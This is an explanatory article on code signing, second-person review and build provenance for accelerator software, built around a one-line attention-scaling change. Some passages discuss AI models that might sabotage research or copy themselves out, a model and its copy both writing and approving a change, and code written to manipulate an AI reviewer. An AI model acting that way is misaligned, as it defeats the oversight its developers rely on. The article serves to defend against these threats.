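# Code signing and review for programs that run on machine learning accelerators

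## The software on an accelerator and the reasons to control it

Code signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to a program so that whoever runs it can check who approved it and that nobody has altered it since. Phone makers and operating-system vendors have used it for years to keep tampered software off their devices. Companies that train and serve large AI models face the same problem, but their most valuable programs run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that do very large numbers of multiplications in parallel. An ordinary computer, called the host, has its own processor (CPU) and operating system and sends programs and data to the accelerator. A hostile change on either the host or the accelerator can alter what the chip computes.

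Signing usually goes with review, in which a second person reads a change before it takes effect. Together they are meant to ensure that machines holding a valuable model run only code that somebody responsible has read and approved. This is difficult because several tools are involved in turning the text a reviewer reads into the instructions a chip executes, and different people control each tool.

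### From source code to arithmetic

Large language models spend much of their computing time on an operation called attention, which sets how much each token (a word or fragment of a word) draws on the tokens around it. The documentation page for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, a function in a widely used open-source machine learning library, gives the operation in about twenty lines of Python. In symbols it is

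Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √E) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text, and E is the width of each query and key. The product Q Kᵀ gives every pair of tokens a raw score. Dividing by √E keeps those scores from growing with the width, and softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one.

No chip can execute that Python. NVIDIA's *NVCC* describes how programs in CUDA C++, the company's extension of C++, become code that its GPUs can run. The compiler first separates the code meant for the host from the code meant for the GPU. It translates the GPU code into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU. Another tool turns the PTX into a cubin, a binary for one generation of hardware. The compiler can then pack cubins for several generations, along with the PTX, into a container called a fatbin, which is stored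 in the same file as the host code. When the application starts, the software loads the version that best matches the GPU. None of these steps attaches a signature.

The result is an operator binary, a compiled program that the accelerator executes to perform an operation such as one matrix multiplication or one attention step. Engineers usually call it a kernel, a term also used for the core of an operating system.

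Some operator binaries do not exist until the program runs. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, when an application supplies PTX, the driver on the host compiles it at run time, which is called just-in-time compilation. This lets old software run on newer chips, but makes it harder to sign the final instructions in advance. The driver caches the compiled code and discards the cache after a driver upgrade, so that applications benefit from the newer compiler. One line of Python can also lead to different binaries. For attention, PyTorch selects one of three implementations based on the inputs, and the output may differ with the choice, according to its documentation.

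Eight layers of software and data help produce an answer. The table lists them from the chip upwards, along with who can normally change each one.

| Layer | What it does | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Device firmware | Starts and manages the chip | The chip maker writes it; the data centre's staff install updates |
| Driver | Connects the host's operating system to the chip and loads programs onto it | The chip maker writes it; the host's administrators choose the version |
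| Runtime library | Allocates memory, copies data, launches operator binaries | The chip maker writes it; the team that packages the application chooses the version |
| Compiler | Translates source code into operator binaries | The chip maker or an open-source project writes it; the build team sets version and options |
| Operator binaries | Do the arithmetic | Library vendors and the company's own performance engineers |
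| Serving program | Receives requests, runs the model, returns the answers | The company's inference engineers |
| Weights | Hold the numbers the model learned in training | Training teams, through training and fine-tuning runs |
| Configuration | Sets options, and decides which model runs where | Operations staff, often without a new build |

The driver's place near the bottom of the list may hide how much it controls. NVIDIA compares it to the operating system of the GPU. Weights and configuration are data, so a signing scheme designed for programs can easily leave them out. Yet *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, describes a model as a pairing of code and weights, and neither is useful without the other. Configuration can do as much damage as code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that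 on 25 August 2025 the company deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its Claude models. For about a week, some users who asked questions in English found stray Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

### A one-line change

Suppose a company serves a language model and maintains its own version of the attention operator, which its build system compiles for the company's accelerators. One line computes the scaling factor:

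`scale_factor = 1 / math.sqrt(query.size(-1))`

An engineer notices that every query in the current model has a width of 64, so the factor always comes to 1/√64 = 0.125. She replaces the calculation with the constant:

`scale_factor = 0.125`

The new line gives the same result as the old one for the model in service. Some months later the company deploys a model whose queries have a width of 128, so the correct scaling factor is about 0.088. Suppose two tokens have raw scores of 8 and 0. Correct scaling turns the scores into 0.71 and 0, and softmax gives them weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The constant in the new line turns them into 1 and 0, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The program runs without crashing or reporting an error, but the model gives too much weight to the highest-scoring token at every attention step.

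The example is an ordinary edit by a well-meaning engineer, but a saboteur could have written the same line. The edit reaches the chip only after a reviewer approves it, the code is built and signed, an admission check allows the job to start on a server, and the operator binary is loaded.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and attestation

Four ideas from computer security do most of the work along that route.

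A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. Changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. Hashing a small program is almost instant, but a CPU can need several minutes to hash the weights of a 100 GB model with SHA-256, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

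A digital signature binds a hash to the holder of a secret. The signer keeps a private key, sk, and publishes a matching public key, pk. For a file m,

σ = Sign(sk, H(m))

Verify(pk, H(m), σ) = accept or reject

Anyone with the public key can verify σ, and only someone with the private key can produce it.

An example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the compiled attention operator has the hash 4. The signer computes 4⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, and gets the signature σ = 16. The verifier computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, which matches the hash of the file, and accepts it. If somebody swaps in a binary whose hash is 5, the verifier still gets 4 from the signature and rejects the file. A forger could recover this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys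 use a product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, that no known method can factor on today's computers. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key signed these exact bytes, but not that the program is any good. Anyone who steals the key can also sign any file.

Provenance is a signed record of the sources, build system and settings that produced a binary. Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast it with a software bill of materials, which lists what a program contains, whereas provenance also covers how the program was built. A verifier can use the record to refuse a binary built on an engineer's laptop and accept one from the protected build system, even if both came from the same source code.

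Attestation lets a remote party check what code and settings a running machine has loaded. The machine's hardware records a hash of them, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the hardware protects. The remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out that attestation depends on the service provider's guarantee that this key has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly. Attestation often comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory neither the rest of the machine nor its operator can read.

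### What unapproved code can do

Accelerator software needs to be controlled because it must have both the prompt and the weights in readable form to multiply them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed needed to serve a model. Whoever controls the code that does the multiplication can therefore access all the data that passes through it.

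The weights are the obvious thing to steal from an accelerator. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a model once someone has it. These figures are two years old, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run one. A thief avoids the training cost and the developer's restrictions, and needs only some computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might infer from the weights. Serving software makes the weights easy to find. *CloakLM* (2026) observes that machine learning frameworks put them in large contiguous blocks of accelerator memory and leave them there for as long as the model is in service.

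Controlling which code runs on an accelerator does not prevent every way of stealing the weights. *CloakLM* also describes Hermes, an earlier attack that reconstructed a neural network from the traffic between host and accelerator, without running anything on the GPU. Signing every operator binary would not have stopped this attack, and the defence against it is to encrypt the traffic.

Sabotage is harder to notice than theft. A changed operator could spoil a training run that takes months, or make a deployed model slightly worse at some kinds of work. There is little public evidence of deliberate sabotage, but accidental faults suggest how long it might go unnoticed. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude in the summer of 2025 to three faults. One, a routing error that began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and a routine change to load balancing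 raised the share to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, as user reports persisted, and deployed the routing fix on 4 September. Since an accidental fault lasted for weeks at a company that was watching for such problems, sabotage with a small and intermittent effect could probably last longer.

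User data is exposed for the same reason as the weights. A serving program holds every prompt and answer in readable form, and one added line can write them to a file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that customers be able to confirm that they are dealing with the real inference system and to audit whether it saves, copies or logs their data.

An insider may also want to use a model without stealing it. Someone with permission to start jobs could load the genuine weights into a different serving program, one without the usual filters and logs, and run his own jobs on the model. The weights never leave the building, so monitoring for large outgoing transfers would not detect this. RAND's recommendations therefore include avoiding interactions with a model that bypass monitoring. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats AI models that might sabotage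 research or copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, though its first draft contains no measures specific to that threat.

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and the field usually describes attackers using RAND's five security levels. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs. SL2 covers professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Each level includes the measures of those below it, so the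 requirements for code grow with each level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants AI laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The experts whom RAND consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker.

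Unauthorised code is only one of nine categories in RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal model weights, so strong defences against it do not make up for weak defences against other methods, such as bribing an employee or entering through an unlocked door.

### Three questions about one binary

Asking whether the software on an accelerator is trustworthy can mean asking who approved the source code, whether the binary was built from that source, or whether that binary is the one running now. Vendors and policies often address only one of these questions but give the impression of addressing all three.

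Review records and signatures on the source establish who approved it. For the attention change, they would show that a named colleague read and approved the line containing 0.125, but they cannot show how the compiler later translated that line.

Provenance records show whether a binary came from the approved source. The attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, exploited customers' trust in that origin. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that intruders planted a Trojan horse in the update process of its network software, which opened back doors at thousands of companies and in the US government. Customers were installing what looked like ordinary updates from a known supplier. But a truthful record of origin does not show that the compiler translated the source correctly. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that Claude uses to pick its next token.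 The rewrite removed an old workaround that had been hiding a bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs. For certain batch sizes the compiled program returned completely wrong results, even though a perfect provenance record would have traced it to the source Anthropic intended.

The hardest of the three questions to settle is whether the approved binary is the one running now, because the answer can change after every earlier check has passed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes how verifying a model on the CPU and then moving it to the GPU leaves a gap in which an attacker can alter it. The host also decides which operator binary to launch, and when. *WarpGuard* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose CPU picks a vision model to suit the task and sends it to the GPU. An attacker who interferes with that transfer can change what the GPU executes,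 even though the program on each chip still appears to follow its permitted paths when inspected separately.

The instructions that run on the chip can change without an attacker. Suppose the company ships its attention operator as PTX, with a colleague's approval, clean provenance and a valid signature. If an administrator then upgrades the driver, the new driver discards the cached binary and recompiles the PTX, which may produce different instructions even though the signed file hasn't changed.

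## Review of code changes by a second person, and the exceptions made for research

At a company that requires two-party review, the engineer who replaced the scaling calculation with 0.125 cannot put the new line into service on her own. A second authorised person must read and approve the change before it joins the company's official code. Companies make the system that stores their code enforce this rule, because a written policy might be enough for an honest engineer in a hurry but would not stop someone who had stolen her password.

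### How software enforces the rule

Programmers keep source code in a version control system, most often Git, which stores each saved state of the files as a revision with its own identifier. In Git, the identifier is a hash. A branch is a named line of development to which programmers add revisions, and companies usually build their releases from a single main branch. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and GitLab let an administrator mark that branch as protected, so that the platform rejects any new revision that does not meet the administrator's conditions.

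SLSA's *Source* sets out conditions for two-party review. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from author to user. A change meets the two-party rule if one trusted person uploads it and a different one reviews it, or if two trusted persons review it. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

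Anyone can type a colleague's name into the author field of a revision, so the platform records which account logged in to propose the attention change. It then shows the reviewer the old line beside the new one. Many companies also name code owners, the engineers responsible for a particular part of the code, and require an owner's approval for every part that a change touches. SLSA lists this as an optional extra. In its account of Binary Authorization for Borg, its internal check on software at deployment, Google describes the owners' approval as the minimum for a change to their system. An owner's approval could matter here because whoever owns the attention operator is more likely than a random colleague to know that the next model will have wider queries.

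An approval has to apply to one exact revision. Otherwise an insider could get a harmless version approved and then edit it before it is merged into the main branch. SLSA therefore requires review of the final revision, and a platform can enforce this by cancelling all approvals whenever the author edits the proposal. An approval also counts only in the repository where the reviewer gave it. If an insider copies the code into a separate repository, has a friend approve the change there and brings it back marked as reviewed, the platform still requires a new review.

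Git can let malicious code into the main branch's history without the reviewer seeing it. Suppose an author proposes two revisions together, one that adds malicious code and one that removes it. The reviewer sees the net difference, which is empty. If the platform keeps both revisions in the main branch's history, someone can still download and run the malicious one. The usual defence is to combine the approved difference into one new revision and discard the original revisions.

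A reviewer can make sense of a changed line of Python, but not of a replaced operator binary or a new set of weights, where every byte may differ. For such files, SLSA recommends that the platform display something a person can interpret, such as the binary's provenance. In practice, the second person then approves where the file came from and has to trust its contents. Accelerator software often needs this weaker kind of review because many operator binaries come ready-made from vendors.

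Review controls must also withstand the people who administer them. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who turns off a branch's protection, adds a change and turns the protection back on. One defence is to review changes to the rules as code. Google does this when someone creates or changes a service's policy, or changes a program's startup settings. SLSA also requires a record of whether controls have been enforced continuously. If a control lapses, the platform may vouch only for revisions made after the control resumed. Staff of the hosting platform could still alter the platform itself. SLSA suggests two-person approval and audit logs for them too, and leaves users to decide whether those are good enough.

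If engineers try to merge 60 changes an hour, SLSA notes, the main branch stays unchanged for only about a minute at a time, which is too short for anyone to review a change against its latest state. Large organisations collect approved changes on a buffer branch, called a merge train, and add them to the main branch together. Nobody has read the resulting revision as a whole, and the platform can certify only that it contains the approved changes and nothing else. The changes may still be unsafe in combination. For example, one engineer might use a constant of 0.125 that assumes a width of 64, while another changes the width to 128. Each change could look fine to a reviewer, but the model would be wrong once both were merged.

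### The levels of the SLSA Source Track

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, announced in November 2025 and still current, added a four-level Source Track that grades how well an organisation controls changes to its code (SLSA, 2025). A separate track grades how it builds binaries.

| Level | What it requires | Example of an attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system that identifies every revision | None in particular |
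| 2 | A complete history, with tamper-resistant records of who changed what, when and under which controls | Rewriting the history to hide a malicious change |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own technical rules | Merging code that skipped a required test |
| 4 | Agreement of two trusted persons to every change on a protected branch | Editing the code after a reviewer has approved it |

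SLSA requires two-party review only at Level 4, which is a compromise. The alpha version of SLSA's *Requirements* also required it only at the highest level, while a draft of the source requirements had it at Level 3. The community could not agree on whether to include the rule and postponed the decision. In an April progress report, SLSA (2025) explained that the drafters were trying again because their analysis had found two-party review to be the strongest control against many kinds of source code tampering. Enterprises tend to adopt it early, but a project with a single maintainer has no second person to review changes. Placing the rule at Level 4 lets such projects reach Level 3. The drafters also suggested that reviewers focus on security, so that the rule isn't read as requiring debate over details such as variable names.

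Under Version 1.2, the platform issues a short certificate of the level each revision reached, which other programs can check automatically. The specification allows only Levels 0 to 3 in this certificate. Taken literally, this leaves platforms with no standard way to certify the level that requires two people, perhaps because the list of allowed values dates from an earlier draft. A company that wants its build system to reject code with only one approver could define its own property for the certificate, which the format permits, or read the more detailed records behind it.

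Exempting robots from review is also risky. The SLSA specification lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates software libraries, from two-party review. But its threat analysis warns that an attacker could take over such a robot, and recommends that two people review every change, including those that robots write. Exempting supposedly harmless files carries a similar danger. SLSA gives the example of a company that waives review for documentation, which it identifies by file extension, so an attacker can avoid review by giving a malicious program that extension.

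Closing all these gaps establishes only that two people approved the change. SLSA explicitly does not cover collusion between two trusted people, a flaw disguised well enough to fool the reviewer, or a reviewer who approves without reading. More reviewers, or more senior ones, make collusion harder, with diminishing returns. The US standards body NIST also suggests rotating the people who give joint approvals, in the catalogue of security controls that Thiergart and colleagues used as the basis of the SL5 draft. Disguised flaws and careless reviewers are harder to deal with, and how often they let bad changes through is an empirical question.

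### How much a reviewer catches

The best-known test of review with deliberately bad changes caused a public controversy in 2021. Researchers had sent patches meant to introduce vulnerabilities, which became known as the "hypocrite commits", to the mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to SLSA, review by two people caught most of the vulnerabilities but not all. SLSA's summary gives no counts, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The test probably makes review look more effective than it would be inside a company, because the kernel maintainers were reviewing patches from outsiders, while a company reviewer knows the colleague who wrote the change and may have worked with them for years.

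In other cases the rule was missing or irrelevant. SLSA describes a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who used his access to add code that redirected money to himself. A second reader could have caught the change. Review could not have stopped the attackers who inserted malicious code into the programming language PHP, because they broke into the server that held its source and could add code without review.

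A small calculation shows what a second reviewer adds. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of bad changes. If another reviewer also misses 30%, and the two fail independently, both miss the same change 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But if both have exactly the same blind spots, everything that gets past one gets past the other, and the pair still misses 30%. For cases in between, let m be the share that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

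P(both miss) = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses a defect with probability m = 0.3, the chance that both miss it is 13% when their misses have a correlation of 0.2, and nearly 20% when the correlation is 0.5. The choice of second reviewer therefore matters a good deal. Two engineers on the serving team both know that queries are 64 wide today, and both would probably accept the constant 0.125. Someone from the team that trains the next model might ask what happens at 128, even if she is no better at reviewing, because she knows something they don't.

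These figures describe ordinary mistakes. A saboteur who knows his colleagues can pick the kind of flaw they tend to overlook, so each attempt has a higher than average chance of success. He can also try repeatedly, and at a miss rate of 9%, ten independent attempts give him a 61% chance of getting at least one past both reviewers (1 − 0.91¹⁰). Inside a company, though, every failed attempt stays on record under his account, and a colleague may become suspicious after the third strange bug in a month. An outsider sending patches to a public project under invented names risks much less.

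### When most of the code comes from AI

Two-party review developed when writing code took longer than reading it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and it does not measure how much of that code a person read closely.

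*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a mid-sized business software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

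The company coped mainly by shifting review to software. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment held at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, with no human reviewer.

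A silent approval may follow a careful reading, so these numbers do not measure attention directly, but they can bound the effect. Suppose again that a proper reading catches 70% of bad changes. If every human review was a proper reading, human reviewers would have caught 62% of all bad changes before the shift and 48% after it. If silent approvals caught nothing, the figures would be 27% and 15%.

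He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. The researchers caution that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures are even less informative about sabotage, because engineers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and a saboteur tries to prevent that. None of them would have caught the constant 0.125, because nothing goes wrong until a wider model arrives months later. The study also covers only one company, which has generous budgets for AI tools and writes business software rather than programs for accelerators. It is good evidence of how heavy use of AI affects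 reviewers' workloads, but it does not measure how many bad changes get through.

AI-written code also makes it less clear who the author is. Suppose the engineer asks a coding agent to speed up the attention operator, the agent proposes the change through its own account, and she approves it. The change involved two accounts, but one person decided both what to write and whether to accept it. SLSA treats this as one actor controlling several accounts, and recommends either barring robot accounts from contributing and reviewing or requiring more human reviewers for what they write. Under its Level 4 rule, an agent's change needs two human reviewers, because the agent that uploaded it is not a trusted person.

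To apply such a rule, the platform must identify which changes an agent wrote. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* reports that the Linux kernel project has a separate label for AI assistance, which gives the agent and the model version, and does not let AI agents add the sign-off by which a person takes responsibility for a patch. It also describes a coding tool that marked revisions as co-written by AI even where the developer had switched AI off, and added the mark after the developer last looked at them. A label that software can add or remove unseen is poor evidence of whether AI wrote a change. The platform's own record of which account submitted the change is a better place to start.

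### Whether an AI can be the second party

Under SLSA's current definitions, an automated reviewer cannot count as a trusted person, because only a human can. A company whose human reviewers can no longer keep up with code changes may still ask whether that definition makes sense.

The case for counting the AI is strongest when the realistic alternative is a person who clicks "approve" without reading. The numbers from He and colleagues allow a rough comparison. This assumes, as before, that proper human reading catches 70% of bad changes and silent approval none, and that human and AI reviewers fail independently. If the AI tool also catches 70% of the bad changes it reviews, the company would have caught about 37% of bad changes before the shift and about 65% after it. The company catches more bad changes than before as long as its AI reviewer catches more than about 22% of those it reviews.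 That is not a demanding standard for ordinary bugs, although He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers.

There is also some evidence from scientific peer review that an AI reviewer notices different things from a human one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Overlap, meaning the same criticism of the same part of a paper, was 3.4% between two human reviewers and 5.1% between a human and an AI. When AI reviewers raised points that no human had raised, the scientists judged 81.8% of them correct. If code review works similarly, the miss rate of an AI paired with a human is close to the 9% calculated above for an independent pair.

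The same study gives a reason not to have AI both write and review code. AI reviewers overlapped with one another 20.9% of the time, about six times as often as humans did. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had picked out, but made only 46% of that panel's specific criticisms. Overlap in what reviewers notice is not quite the same as overlap in what they miss. Still, when a model writes code and the same model or a close relative reviews it, it is sensible to assume that their misses are strongly correlated, which moves the calculated chance that both miss a flaw from 9% back towards 30%.

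An AI reviewer's average miss rate is a poor guide to how well it will stop a deliberate attacker. An insider with access to the same model or a similar one may well be able to test a malicious change on it repeatedly and submit only a version that passed, which he could not do with a human colleague. Thiergart and colleagues add that code can contain material written to manipulate the AI that reviews it, and they describe reliable detection of such material as an unsolved research problem. Whoever sets the AI reviewer's instructions can also weaken its review of everyone's code, so changes to those instructions need a second person's approval too.

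The SL5 draft also raises the possibility that the model itself is the insider. If the model wrote a change and another copy of it approved the change, the rule that no insider can act alone has failed, even though the platform recorded two parties.

These points suggest that heavy use of AI review can make a company safer against accidents but less safe against saboteurs. If the AI reviewer catches nothing that a prepared attacker submits, the company is left with the 15% that human readers catch, down from 27%. It makes sense to let an AI review everything, but for code that will run on machines holding valuable weights, the second party should still be a person who has read the change, and the company should check that the reading takes place. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go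 through without human review. Under that approach, changes to the attention operator would always need a human reader, while a change to the colour of a button on an internal web page probably would not.

### Research code

The practices described so far are meant for code that someone finishes, submits and runs for months. In much machine learning research, a researcher instead changes a line, runs the program, studies the result and changes another line, perhaps dozens of times a day. Most of these versions are wrong or pointless, and nobody will run them again. A colleague who had to approve each one would do little else and would soon approve them without reading them.

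Google's Binary Authorization for Borg normally requires production code to have been reviewed. In its account of the system, last updated in May 2024, Google says that human review before deployment does not suit iterative development of machine learning code or high-frequency data analysis. For these it uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review", which it does not specify.

Google's account also describes weaker controls. Development and testing jobs that have no access to sensitive data may run with fewer checks. A service without sensitive data can have a policy that requires only that its code be auditable. This means Google can trace the running program back to readable source, which it keeps for at least 18 months even if the author never submitted it. For research, such a rule would be very little burden, since researchers could run what they like as long as the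 system keeps a copy. It would deter insiders who expect an investigation and help investigators afterwards, but it would not prevent the theft of weights, which an investigation could not undo.

Google does not explain whether its exempt machine learning jobs can read the weights of its most valuable models. If they can, an attacker could try to use the exemption to reach those weights, and outsiders cannot judge how well Google's unnamed controls would prevent this. If they cannot, the exemption is fairly harmless but does not help researchers who need the weights.

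### The split in the SL5 draft

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues starts from the NIST control CM-7(5), which tells organisations to list the programs they authorise and block everything else, a policy known as allow-by-exception. The draft applies this control most strictly in weight enclaves, the isolated zones of machines with direct access to the protected weights. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves, so nobody can type and run commands there.

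The draft describes a wider network outside the enclaves, cut off from the internet, where people can run code that has not gone through full human review. This is mainly meant for automated research, in which a protected model writes and runs experiments far faster than people could read them. Those experiments run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. For software outside the confined machines, the draft recommends that organisations apply allow-by-exception while balancing security against speed.

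For work that doesn't need the protected weights, researchers lose little under this arrangement except an internet connection. They, or the models working for them, can try hundreds of ideas on small models without asking anyone. If an experiment turns out well, somebody later has to make its code fit to test, sign and run in an enclave. If AI wrote that code, its reviewers may face the same flood that He and colleagues measured. Human attention may be most valuable in this review, because far fewer programs go through it than run outside the enclave.

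The weights are not the only concern under this arrangement. The draft's list of critical assets also includes the inputs and outputs of the protected models, and research and software that would help a rival build comparable ones. Much of that has to be in the wider network for researchers to do their jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that such knowledge is hard to contain because it sits in code on developers' drives, in documents and messages, and in people's heads. It is also worth stealing because, according to the report, improvements in algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unreviewed code in a confined machine may be able to read the ideas behind the weights without ever accessing the weights themselves, depending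 on what its limited privileges include.

Unreviewed experiments can also mislead people into adopting a worse training method if a bug or sabotage by a model produces a false result. The code they later sign for the enclave could implement that method correctly, so reviewing it would not reveal the problem, though repeating the experiment with independently written code might.

### Work that needs the weights

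Google's exemption conflicts with the SL5 draft on training and interpretability. The draft places training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour) inside the enclaves. Its strictest rule would therefore apply to some of the work that Google considers unsuited to review before it runs.

A researcher might want to know which attention steps a model uses when it recognises that it is being tested. She might record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, then adjust her program and record others, getting through thirty versions in an afternoon. If each version needed half a day for testing and signing, the same thirty would take fifteen working days, and she would probably ask fewer and safer questions. The delay would fall partly on the people best placed to find out whether the model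 is itself the insider threat that the draft describes.

A researcher has several ways to avoid the delay of review. She could explore on a smaller, unprotected model in the wider network and bring only the finished program into the enclave, but the behaviour she wants to study may appear only in the large model. Or the company could sign one general tool that records whichever activations she selects in a settings file. This would cover a lot of routine work, but each added option increases what one person can make the tool do without review, and a settings file flexible enough to express any calculation is in effect an interactive coding environment.

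The draft limits how fast data may leave an enclave, which restricts exporting the activations to study them outside. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. One token then yields 2 MB, and a million tokens yield 2 TB, as much as the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter. A limit tight enough to stop someone smuggling out the weights would also block this export. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The activations are also sensitive themselves, since they come from inside the protected model.

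A company could also exempt interpretability researchers and let them work interactively in the enclave. One person could then run code that nobody has read on a machine that holds the weights in readable form, which two-party review exists to prevent. Control AC-3(2) of the SL5 draft could help narrow the exemption. It requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, at least one of them a custodian with the highest clearance, and recommends enforcing this technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key between them. A company could require this joint approval to open each session, record everything typed in it and allow no data out until a second person has looked at it. This would still be slower than a notebook on a laptop, and the colleague watching would have to understand the work well enough to notice something odd. The draft does not propose this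 arrangement, and its ban on interactive coding has no exception for interpretability.

Researchers do not have to follow these rules yet. The task force behind the draft wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Laboratories therefore have time to find out which research tools can be signed once and reused, and how much interpretability work needs a live session with the largest model.

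## Building approved source into a traceable binary

After a second person approves the line `scale_factor = 0.125`, the source must still be compiled into an operator binary, which the reviewer will never read. If the engineer compiled it on her own laptop, the company would have only her word that the binary came from the approved code, and malware could have altered it without her knowledge. Companies can avoid this by compiling on a shared build service that follows instructions in the reviewed code and keeps a signed record of each build.

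### One build, step by step

The service first fetches the source at a fixed revision. A request to build the main branch is ambiguous because colleagues may merge other changes before the build starts, so the service looks up the hash of the branch's latest revision and uses that hash from then on. The hash also lets it confirm that this is the code the reviewers approved. The service downloads the files directly from the version control system, since a copy that passed through someone's laptop could have changed.

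It then collects the dependencies, the outside software the build needs. For the attention operator, these include a compiler, a library of mathematical routines and probably some Python packages. Engineers record the exact version and hash of each dependency in a lockfile next to the source. The service hashes every file it downloads and stops if a hash doesn't match, so nobody can swap in a different file under the same name.

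*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system that also combines the hashes of all inputs in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing one byte of any input changes that final hash. Combining the hashes in pairs lets a company prove to an auditor that a build included a particular library without revealing the other inputs. Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which makes Kettle, so their account of its merits is not independent.

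The service compiles the program on a machine that it creates for this one build and destroys afterwards. Engineers cannot log in to the machine, and it loses its network connection once the inputs have arrived. The restrictions are strict because a build runs more than the compiler. Build scripts can execute any command, and packages may run their own programs during installation. The service therefore has to treat every job as potentially hostile and protect itself and all other jobs from it.

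When the compiler finishes, the service hashes the operator binary, writes the provenance record and signs it. The job must not write its own record, because a hostile job could falsely record the approved source as its input. For the same reason, the job must not have access to the signing key.

### The provenance record

SLSA publishes a standard format for provenance as well as the review levels. For the attention change, a shortened record might look like this.

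| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | attention.fatbin, hash 9c41… | The file that came out of the build |
| buildType | Operator build, version 3 | The template for this kind of build |
| externalParameters | Repository "operators", branch "main" | Choices open to whoever requested the build |
| resolvedDependencies | Source revision 7be2…, compiler 51d0…, maths library e83a… | Files that went into the build |
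| builder.id | Main build service | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the record |
| metadata | Run 48213, started at 10:42 | Details that help an investigator find the logs |

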